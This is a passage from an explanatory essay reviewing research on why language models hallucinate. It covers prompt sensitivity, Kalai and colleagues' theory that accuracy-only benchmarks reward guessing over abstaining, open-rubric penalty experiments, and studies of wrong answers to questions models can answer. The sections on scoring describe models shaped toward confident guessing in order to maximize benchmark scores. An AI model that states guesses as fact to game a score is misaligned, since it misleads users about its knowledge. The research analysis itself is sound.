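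|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If rewording shifts the state by (4, 3), a distance of 5, the ceiling is 2.5 and the estimated change is 2.4, enough to multiply the answer's probability by 11. If the shift is (4, −3), the ceiling is still 2.5 but the estimated change is zero. To the extent that the estimate is accurate, a low ceiling therefore means the two probabilities are close together, but with a high ceiling they may or may not differ.

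Liu and Chu calculated the ceiling at each layer of 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They used 12 prompt templates and 500 examples from each dataset. In Llama-3.2-3B, on school science questions, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70, and the ceiling rose even though the gradient shrank.

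They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. They argue that language models spread equivalent inputs apart, so the models have to learn each one separately and may learn some better than others. This resembles the view of Cox and colleagues that models fit token sequences without fully learning the meaning those sequences share.

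The comparison is weaker than it looks. For the images, the researchers scaled every list to length 1, which limits distances to 2, so a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Without it, if both hidden states doubled in size from one layer to the next, the distance between them would double too, even though the prompts were no less alike. The final outputs also differ by the same amount whichever layer the calculation starts from, so an upper bound that rises from layer to layer doesn't mean the difference is growing.

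Some evidence supports the account's predictions. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states further than stray spaces and punctuation did, and paraphrases that replaced up to three words moved them least. Changing the order of the tokens moved them further than swapping in a synonym. In other models, Romanou and colleagues similarly found that heavy typos did more harm than paraphrases.

Within each family, models with higher average ceilings also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, but each family contained only two or three models. In another experiment, Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of the two prompts to match at one layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference passes through those states, but almost any theory of prompt sensitivity would predict that.

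They also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the correct token's score than the question did. This may partly reflect the scoring problem that Hua and colleagues found, because the correct token in a multiple-choice test is usually an option letter, and not every template prompts the model to answer with a letter.

Liu and Chu acknowledge that a first-order expansion may introduce errors. It is reliable only for small shifts, but they argue that the shifts are large. They also didn't measure how often each wording occurred in training, so their results can't show that unfamiliar wordings cause the larger shifts.

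Even so, treating a change of wording as a shift in the answer's probability helps explain which answers switch. Suppose a model gives one candidate answer 52% and another 48%. Their log probabilities differ by ln(52/48), or 0.08, so a slight shift can reverse their order. At 95% and 5%, the difference is 2.94, and the same shift will leave the order unchanged. A small sensitivity inside the model could therefore change many of its answers to questions it knows poorly and few of its answers to those it knows well.

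### Telling true from false

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have a more developed theory of why models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set it out in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (reading its answers in day-month order). The correct date is in the autumn.

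The argument shows that the first phase of training would produce errors even if the training data contained no false statements. It does so by comparing the task of generating true texts with that of telling true texts from false ones.

Take a finite collection of plausible texts, V of them true and E of them false. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, and so are true, while the other half are false texts picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We count it as judging a text true if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, and as judging it false otherwise. It can make two kinds of mistake:

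- It can judge a false text true. That text makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
- It can judge true texts false. Suppose these texts make up a share b of the training text, and therefore b/2 of the test. A model that matches the training text well will also give a total probability of about b to all the texts below the threshold. The true ones can account for at most V/E of this, because there are at most V of them and each gets no more than 1/E. The rest is probability that the model gives to false texts.

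In both cases, mistakes on the test imply about twice as much false output. Adding them up gives

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. Calibration has so far concerned how often answers are right, but here it concerns how often texts occur.

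δ should be small after the first phase of training, because that phase adjusts the model to fit the training text better. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by one suitable factor and rescaling the rest would improve that fit.

The birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. A model that has no idea of someone's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, and 1/365 is below 1/364, so the model judges every date false, including the right one. It gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, and the bound is

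2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 99.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a response the text never contains, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem rules out a model that fits the training text closely and also avoids errors on facts it could not have learned, but not one that avoids errors by departing from the text.

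### Facts that appear once

The next step is to estimate how many facts a model could not have learned. Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model can get them right in sentences it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one is missing from the training text, a model can't work it out from the rest.

A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often missing facts will come up, even though nobody can count them directly. Suppose a collection has ten mentions of birthdays, with five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for two other people. If you remove one mention at random, the chance that the other nine don't include that person is 2 in 10, because only two people are mentioned just once. So about 20% of further mentions should be of people who are not yet in the collection. The share of mentions that are the only one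 of their fact is called the singleton rate.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) uses this estimate to derive a lower bound on errors. Training cannot depend on an answer missing from the training data, so the proof can treat the right answer as if it were picked at random after training. No matter how the model judges the possible answers to an unseen question, it gets half of the true-or-false test for that question wrong on average. The general theorem doubles this half to bound the error rate, which is therefore at least about as high as the share of unseen facts.

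With N training examples and E wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model that has completed only the first phase should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms lower this bound more for smaller collections. With a million examples, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million, the guaranteed rate rises to 18%.

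The bound uses the number of facts that occur once to estimate the number that don't occur at all. It does not imply that models forget whatever they have read only once. The supplement describes a procedure that memorises every answer it has seen, including those seen once, and guesses at random otherwise. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound cannot be much higher without further assumptions.

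Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), without prompts or the option of declining to answer. When that option is added, a model learns from its training text how often people say "I don't know" to each question, but the gaps in those people's knowledge differ from the model's own. If everyone who writes about a birthday knows the date, the model will learn to give a date even when it doesn't know the right one.

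Kalai and colleagues say a follow-up by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

The errors this theory describes are "confident" only in that the model states them without hedging. DeepSeek, for example, gave a different date on each attempt. A wrong answer will also have high probability only if something else favours it, such as the surname pattern that Wang and colleagues planted.

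### Unfamiliar prompts in the theory

The version of the theorem with prompts assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as they occur in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and add that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. That is reasonable to expect, but they don't prove it.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues go slightly further and list out-of-distribution prompts as another frequent source of errors, by analogy with the well-known failures of classifiers on unfamiliar data. Their example is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question they think may be unlikely in training data. The example is odd because the riddle is old and familiar. They also suggest unfamiliarity as a possible but lesser reason why models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1,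 a reasoning model, counted reliably by spelling the word out. The two had probably trained on similar data, which suggests that the errors had more to do with the model than with the question.

The *Nature* article drops this discussion of unfamiliar prompts. Neither version contains a theorem about how errors grow as prompts become less familiar.

Another reason paraphrases fit the theory badly is that its part about arbitrary facts assumes the right answer to each prompt is random and independent of the others. Two wordings of the Balfour question would count as unrelated facts, and learning one would not help with the other. Real models carry most of what they learn from one wording to the next, as their small losses on good paraphrases show. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each fact has a single written form. They expect more hallucinations when a fact can be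 stated in several ways, but again do not prove it. So the theory predicts how often a model will lack an answer, but cannot predict when a change of wording will make the model lose an answer it has.

### After the first phase of training

Whether these bounds apply to finished chatbots depends on δ, which later training can make large. Charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Later training can therefore worsen a related kind of calibration, though the charts don't measure δ itself.

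This is not a serious objection to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The preprint describes a trivial system that never hallucinates, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

The *Nature* article concludes that a well-trained chatbot should be poorly calibrated. Calibration here refers to how closely the chatbot's output matches its training text. A chatbot that says "I don't know" where the text would give a date departs from the text, but its stated confidence could still be accurate.

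The theorem therefore explains errors that arise early in training, which later training could in principle remove. Kalai and colleagues argue that many remain because of how researchers score models.

### Scores that reward a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model scores 0.6 points on average by giving it and 0 by abstaining. Guessing scores higher on average than abstaining even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

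Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. At 60% confidence the expected score is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so abstaining is better. In general, with a penalty L and a confidence p, answering pays if p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means that p has to exceed L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

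Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

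Results from two OpenAI models show how the choice of score can matter. The group ran both models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that abstaining would earn nothing and the model should make its best guess. The figures are percentages of the 4,326 questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
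| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

When given only the questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, about 6% correctly and 56% incorrectly. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been right to abstain.

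It was still far from cautious. Of the bare questions it chose to answer, it got 57% wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini.

### Whether scores drive training

Scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing, as simple arithmetic shows. Whether this is why chatbots guess depends on how companies develop them. Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and methods, and note that Google and OpenAI report many of the same benchmarks when they release models. This makes the explanation plausible, but they don't test it. A proper test would compare two models developed in the same way, except that versions of one were chosen by accuracy and versions of the other by a score that penalises wrong answers.

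GPT-5-mini complicates this explanation. OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy as a result, so a developer can accept lower accuracy. The group could reply that lower accuracy is still a real disadvantage, and that fewer developers will accept it when leaderboards show only accuracy.

Other parts of training can teach a model to give false answers. Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's denials of real inventions to particular training examples, so explaining them doesn't require an incentive to guess. People who rate responses may also prefer confident answers to hesitant ones. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove either cause.

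Still, models seem to guess partly because of how they interpret the task. A single instruction completely changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour, and Kim and colleagues found that models made far fewer persistent, unhedged errors when told they could say "I don't know".

### Stating the penalty in the question

Some versions of the American SAT penalized wrong answers, and several Indian entrance examinations still do. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main benchmarks and telling the model about them, in what they call an open rubric. Each question would include the scoring, for example 1 point for a right answer, -3 for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know".

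The best level of caution differs from one test to the next, so a model has to guess how cautious to be if a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do well at every penalty level by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. Testers can then vary the penalty and see whether the model adjusts, without having to agree on one penalty for all purposes.

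The group tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have newer successors. They wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers the question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

The table shows average SimpleQA scores with and without this check. For the second pair of columns, the question included the scoring rule for abstentions and errors, which was equivalent to a penalty of 1.

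| Model | Accuracy, bare question | Accuracy, with check | Score, penalty stated | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model and raised every score under the stated penalty. But it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

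Much of this comes from having a penalty at all. When the group applied the same penalty without telling the models, the check still helped all four. For instance, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty added more for models that weren't using the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.43 to 0.46.

The article also reports that the check helps under an open rubric with no penalty, where the score is accuracy. But abstaining would be pointless under this rubric, so the check has the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This unsurprisingly improves accuracy, but the improvement doesn't show that a method based on abstaining can do the same.

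Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the check, which is worse than saying "I don't know" to every question. A model can follow the rule only if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

The experiment used short factual questions and involved no training, so it shows how open rubrics could change which method a developer prefers, but not whether developers who adopted them would produce more reliable chatbots. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty for an error might go back to guessing when the prompt omits it.

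### Errors on facts the model has learned

The theory best explains errors on questions that a model has no way of answering, and it explains less about known-answer errors. If a model names Campbell-Bannerman under two wordings and Asquith under a third, the fact was in its training data, so the singleton rate is irrelevant to the mistake.

Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few references should be singletons. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They point out that this doesn't contradict a lower bound on errors, since the actual number can be higher, and suggest that neural networks may store such titles poorly. Learning theory calls this a "poor model", one that cannot represent the facts well or hasn't been fitted to them well.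 Known-answer errors could be classified the same way, but that wouldn't explain why one wording succeeds and another fails.

Penalties would not deal with all of them either. Suppose the prompt states that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If the third wording leads the model to assign 52% to Asquith and 48% to Campbell-Bannerman, a model that follows the rule will abstain. If the wording raises Asquith to 90%, the model expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it gives the wrong answer, Asquith, and loses 3. Asking twice in the same words would seldom help, since both answers would be "Asquith" about 81% of the time.

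## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A wrong answer may be a known-answer error, or it may come from ignorance, meaning the model never learned the fact. The answer "Asquith" looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to try other prompts before they can classify the error.

### Testing knowledge first

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues first established which questions a model could answer, then changed the prompt. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Most tests covered three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), each with and without instruction tuning.

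Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt included three worked examples. The researchers treated a question as known only if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly.

This test is strict, but a model can pass it on some questions where it only slightly favors the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a single wrong answer 40%. Greedy decoding will produce the right answer, and at a temperature of 0.5 each sample has a 69% chance of being right. All five samples will then be right about 16% of the time. If the probabilities are 80% and 20% instead, all five will be right about 74% of the time. A slight change of prompt could make the model get some of these questions wrong.

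The researchers then put extra text in front of the known questions and recorded the greedy answer. One version imitates a child who wants help with a school project, and nothing in it hints that an answer should be wrong. Another tells a story about two students, Alice and Bob. Bob is the weaker student, needs only half marks to pass, and should guess rather than leave a question blank. The story contains deliberate spelling mistakes, such as "guss". The correct answers stay the same, but a model that continues the story plausibly might have Bob get some questions wrong.

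Most answers did not change. With the child's request, the counts in the paper imply that the models without instruction tuning got 2–4% of the known TriviaQA questions and 6–11% of the known Natural Questions questions wrong. The instruction-tuned versions got 5–8% and 9–17% wrong. These figures are conservative because the researchers discarded 10–45% of the apparent errors, including answers that contained a synonym of the reference answer.

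However, the altered prompts also had one worked example instead of three. A control with one example and no extra text would show how many errors came from the missing examples.

### How certain the wrong answers were

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by first-token probability, by the gap between the top two tokens, and by semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, grouping the answers by meaning can make a large difference. Suppose a model names Greenland's national animal ten times. It answers "polar bear" four times, "the polar bear" twice, "Ursus maritimus" once and "Arctic fox" three times. Grouping by exact wording gives four groups and an entropy of 1.28. Grouping by meaning gives seven answers against three, and the entropy is

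−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61.

The researchers sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and used DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, to group answers with the same meaning. The formula in their paper averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size. It gives 0.78 for the Greenland example and 0.69 for an even split, so answers split more evenly would count as more certain. But the paper reports values such as 0.14, which that formula cannot produce if the groups' probabilities add up to 1, so the researchers' code presumably uses the usual weighted sum.

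The cutoff between certain and uncertain answers was the one that minimized the total number of errors above it and correct answers below it. It was set using equal numbers of errors and correct answers, which made it stricter than the natural mix would have, since errors are rare. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the cutoff, depending on the model and the measure of certainty.

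Whenever the two groups overlap, some errors will exceed even the best cutoff, so some "certain" errors are expected. The cutoff also varies by model, and an error can count as certain at a fairly low probability. One of the paper's examples has a first-token probability of only 0.31. In a more striking example, Mistral's instruction-tuned version correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book in the knowledge test, but after the child's request it answered "J.K. Rowling", the book's author, with a probability of 0.99.

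Two of the paper's six examples are not clearly errors. Asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness", which is the usual term in ecology. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma's instruction-tuned version changed its answer from June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. The question doesn't specify which version it means. Six examples are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but a test that accepts only one reference answer will count them as hallucinations.

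Simhi and colleagues argue that certain errors are a distinct group rather than noise, because the same ones tend to recur under both prompts. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. For Mistral on TriviaQA, certain errors had a similarity of 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors. The appendix adds a stricter comparison with the least certain errors, which had a similarity of 23%. The gap between certain and least certain errors was wider for the instruction-tuned version, at 36% against 14%. A model's level of certainty about a question, whether high or low, seems to carry over from one prompt to the next. This alone would make certain errors overlap more than randomly chosen ones, even if they had the same cause as other errors.

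### Errors under ordinary instructions

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried prompts more natural than the Alice and Bob story on the same three models without instruction tuning. They classified errors by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly and by whether it gives the wrong answer with high certainty.

The researchers again tested knowledge with six attempts at each question and three worked examples. The models were right every time on about 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31–35% of Natural Questions items. They were never right on about 30% of TriviaQA and 60–64% of Natural Questions, which the researchers classified as ignorance. The researchers set aside the remaining 3–5%.

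The small middle group helps show how many known questions could be near toss-ups. If Llama had a 60% chance of answering each middle question on TriviaQA correctly, similar questions that passed by luck would make up about 1% of the known ones. If the chance were 80%, they would make up about 15%. Outright toss-ups are therefore rare among the known questions, but weaker knowledge could explain a fair number of the later errors.

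The researchers then added one of four kinds of text, along with a single worked example:

- Truthful prompts, ten in all, tell the model to be accurate.
- Persona prompts, also ten, imitate particular speakers, such as someone who hesitates and apologizes for asking.
- The Alice and Bob story is the same as before, with its spelling mistakes.
- Realistic prompts include requests for help like those in real chatbot conversations, and a carefully written instruction with several paraphrases. There were 56 of these, but the researchers used only ten to compare error rates. In a small study, people rated the realistic prompts as much more neutral than jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

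The table shows the percentage of known questions that each model then got wrong.

| Model and questions | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 |
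| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The paper's text gives an average of about 10% for each model, but these figures average 6–9%. The models made these errors even when instructed to be truthful. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the knowledge test, then named the Arctic fox when prompted to be meticulously accurate.

The rates differ little between the columns. If unfamiliar text were the main cause, a misspelled story about two students should have done far more harm than a plain request for accuracy, but it did only slightly more. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because nobody measured how common either text was in training, and any instruction may be unusual for models without instruction tuning. The similar rates may instead come from something all the prompts shared, such as the loss of two worked examples.

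The added text still affected which questions the models got wrong. Within one model, the errors under different kinds of text had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29–0.47. If the missing examples were the only cause, the model should have gotten the same questions wrong each time.

Errors also differed between models. The sets of questions that two models knew were fairly similar (about 0.82 for TriviaQA and 0.64 for Natural Questions), but their errors on questions that both knew had a similarity of only 0.09–0.16. Faulty questions and reference answers would tend to make several models appear wrong at once, so they probably do not explain most of the errors. The researchers also checked 40 apparent errors by hand and found that only one was essentially correct. However, they checked against the reference answers, so they could have missed a second valid answer like Molly Parker.

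### Why the two kinds of error need different remedies

To test their division between ignorance and known-answer errors, Simhi and colleagues used activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is producing an answer. They averaged the model's internal states over questions it had answered correctly, to get F, and over questions it had answered wrongly, to get H. They then replaced each state E with

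E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength of the push. If F is (0.6, 0.2), H is (0.4, 0.5) and α is 2, then a state of (0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.9, −0.2). They applied the push to 48 attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between tokens.

Steering adds no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the known-answer errors and 5–7% of the errors classified as ignorance. Known-answer errors were easier to correct in all three models and with all four kinds of text.

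This supports the division, but about four in five known-answer errors remained after steering. The same pattern could arise if steering merely disturbed the model. In a known-answer error, the right answer is probably a close competitor, so a disturbance will sometimes restore it, whereas a model with no good candidate will usually produce another wrong answer.

A developer may be able to fix some wrong answers to questions the model can already answer without giving it new information. If the model lacks the fact, the developer has to supply it, for example in a document in the prompt or through further training.

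### How often both conditions hold

To measure how certain models were of their errors, *HACK* used all 56 realistic prompts and added instruction-tuned models. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on questions the model could answer counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

These are shares of errors, so they make the problem sound more common than it is. With realistic prompts, Mistral got 4.9% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors were certain by first-token probability. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that Mistral was both wrong and certain on just under 1% of known questions. For Natural Questions, the estimate is nearly 4%. Both are rough, because the error rates come from ten prompts and the certainty figures from 56.

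Measured by semantic entropy, the results would be only about 0.6% and 2%. One reason for the difference may be that right and wrong answers can begin the same way. When asked for the name of a solid with five flat faces, Gemma answered "pentahedron" in the knowledge test and "pentagon" after an instruction to be accurate. If the model splits both words after "pent", that token can have a high probability even when the two words are about equally likely.

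A certain known-answer error may be uncommon, but software that looks for low certainty will miss it by definition.

### The same questions with shuffled prompts

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether a model's choice on a multiple-choice question stays the same across equivalent prompts. They did not try to establish what the model knows. They tested 16 open models dating from 2021 to 2024, including several Llama versions and older models such as OPT-30B.

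The researchers changed the prompts differently for each benchmark. For TruthfulQA, they put the six worked examples in 50 different orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, has no worked examples or listed options to shuffle, so they used ten automatic paraphrases.

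Their main measure, which they call ambiguity, is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes under at least one prompt. The table shows percentages for three of the models.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy | Wiki-FACTOR ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33.0 | 21.8 | 50.3 | 47.1 | 34.8 | 60.5 |
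| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 39.3 | 17.1 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| OPT-30B | 22.6 | 23.4 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 28.3 | 50.0 |

On Med-HALT, each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point across prompts, yet Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer on three in five questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer about half as often.

A question counts toward ambiguity if even one of 50 prompts changes the model's choice, including from one wrong option to another, so ambiguity does not measure how often answers change between right and wrong. Many of these models did little better on Med-HALT than random guessing, which would score about 20–25%, so much of their instability probably comes from a lack of knowledge. Some questions also refer to medical images that the dataset does not include.

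Ganesh and colleagues used a second measure, self-consistency, to separate stable choices from unstable ones. It is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice. If nine of ten prompts lead to one option and the tenth to another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With eight against two, it falls to 0.68. They set the boundary at 0.8, so a stable choice has to occur under roughly nine prompts in ten.

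By this measure, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, a much larger share of the errors were unstable. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the difference to TruthfulQA's focus on popular misconceptions. This is plausible, but the prompt changes also differed between the benchmarks, and reordering a question's options may disrupt a model more than reordering the examples that precede the question.

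The scoring may also add instability. The researchers counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, a method that Hua and colleagues say exaggerates sensitivity. On Med-HALT, the software compared only the option labels. A model that tends to pick "A" when unsure would therefore appear to change its answer whenever the order of the options changed.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores meant to detect hallucinations. For each model, they averaged each score over right and wrong answers, and separately over stable and unstable ones, then tested whether the averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They conclude that detectors track consistency and not correctness, but their results show a less absolute contrast. Across the three benchmarks and four scores, stable and unstable answers differed at the usual 5% level in 11 of 12 tests, and right and wrong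 answers differed in 6 of 12. On TruthfulQA, where stable errors were most common, none of the four scores reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Trying hundreds of prompts

Kim and colleagues searched much harder for a correct answer. They made 600 attempts at each question that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had initially got wrong, combining 30 paraphrases with four instructions and five decoding settings. Three of the instructions asked only for an answer, and the fourth allowed "I don't know". One decoding setting was greedy, and the other four sampled at temperatures of 0.2 or 0.7.

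An error counts as unstable, or a "semantic illusion" in the paper's terms, if any attempt produces the right answer. It counts as stable, or a "confabulation", if every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt. If every attempt fails to produce the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, the error falls into a separate category for uncertainty.

With ten paraphrases and the three answer-only instructions, 62% of the errors were unstable. Nearly all the rest were the persistent, unhedged errors described earlier, and the models replaced most of those with expressions of doubt when a fourth instruction allowed them to say "I don't know". With that instruction, the unstable share was almost the same, at 64%. Most of these models' errors were therefore on questions they could answer under some condition.

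Labels based on ten paraphrases mostly matched those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Further attempts can turn a stable error into an unstable one but not the reverse, because one right answer makes an error unstable however many wrong answers follow. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of stable errors as an upper limit on how often the models could not produce the answer.

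The same rule can mistake luck for knowledge. For a typical unstable question, only about 17% of the paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt. In 30 independent attempts, it will be right at least once with probability

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Similar prompts tend to produce similar answers, so real attempts are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, over hundreds of attempts, even weak guessing may produce one correct answer.

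Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases gave away the answers by comparing the probability of the correct answer after each paraphrase with its probability after the original question. The log ratio of the two was centered near zero for both stable and unstable errors, which suggests that hints were not the main reason for the recoveries and that a typical paraphrase did not make the correct answer more likely. Some recoveries may therefore come from sampling or small fluctuations rather than from better wording.

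The labels nevertheless predict which errors are easier to correct. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based methods, none of which had access to the paraphrases or labels. Of the errors they flagged under the answer-only labels, these methods corrected about 30% of the unstable ones and 4% of the stable ones. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the stable errors. This fits the steering results, in which known-answer errors were also easier to correct without new information.

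### What it means for a model to know an answer

All six attempts in the *HACK* knowledge test use the same wording. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Asquith" under nine of ten wordings and correctly answers "Campbell-Bannerman" under the tenth. If the test uses one of the nine, Simhi and colleagues will classify the error as ignorance. Kim and colleagues will classify the same error as unstable once they try the tenth wording, and so treat the knowledge as accessible.

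The choice of rule could change how a large share of errors are classified. Simhi and colleagues classified about 30% of TriviaQA questions as unknown, while Kim and colleagues found a correct answer to more than 60% of the questions that their models had first got wrong. The two studies' models and questions only partly overlap, so we cannot combine the figures exactly. But many of the questions that *HACK* classifies as unknown would probably count as known if the test included more wordings.

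The definition of a known-answer error used here is also lenient, since it requires only one correct answer under another prompt. Reporting the share of reasonable prompts that a model answers correctly is more informative, since it treats knowledge as a matter of degree. A model that answers "Campbell-Bannerman" to 95% of such prompts has clearly learned the fact, and its occasional "Asquith" is a failure to apply that knowledge to another wording. But if it answers correctly to only 5%, calling the other answers known-answer errors would be misleading.

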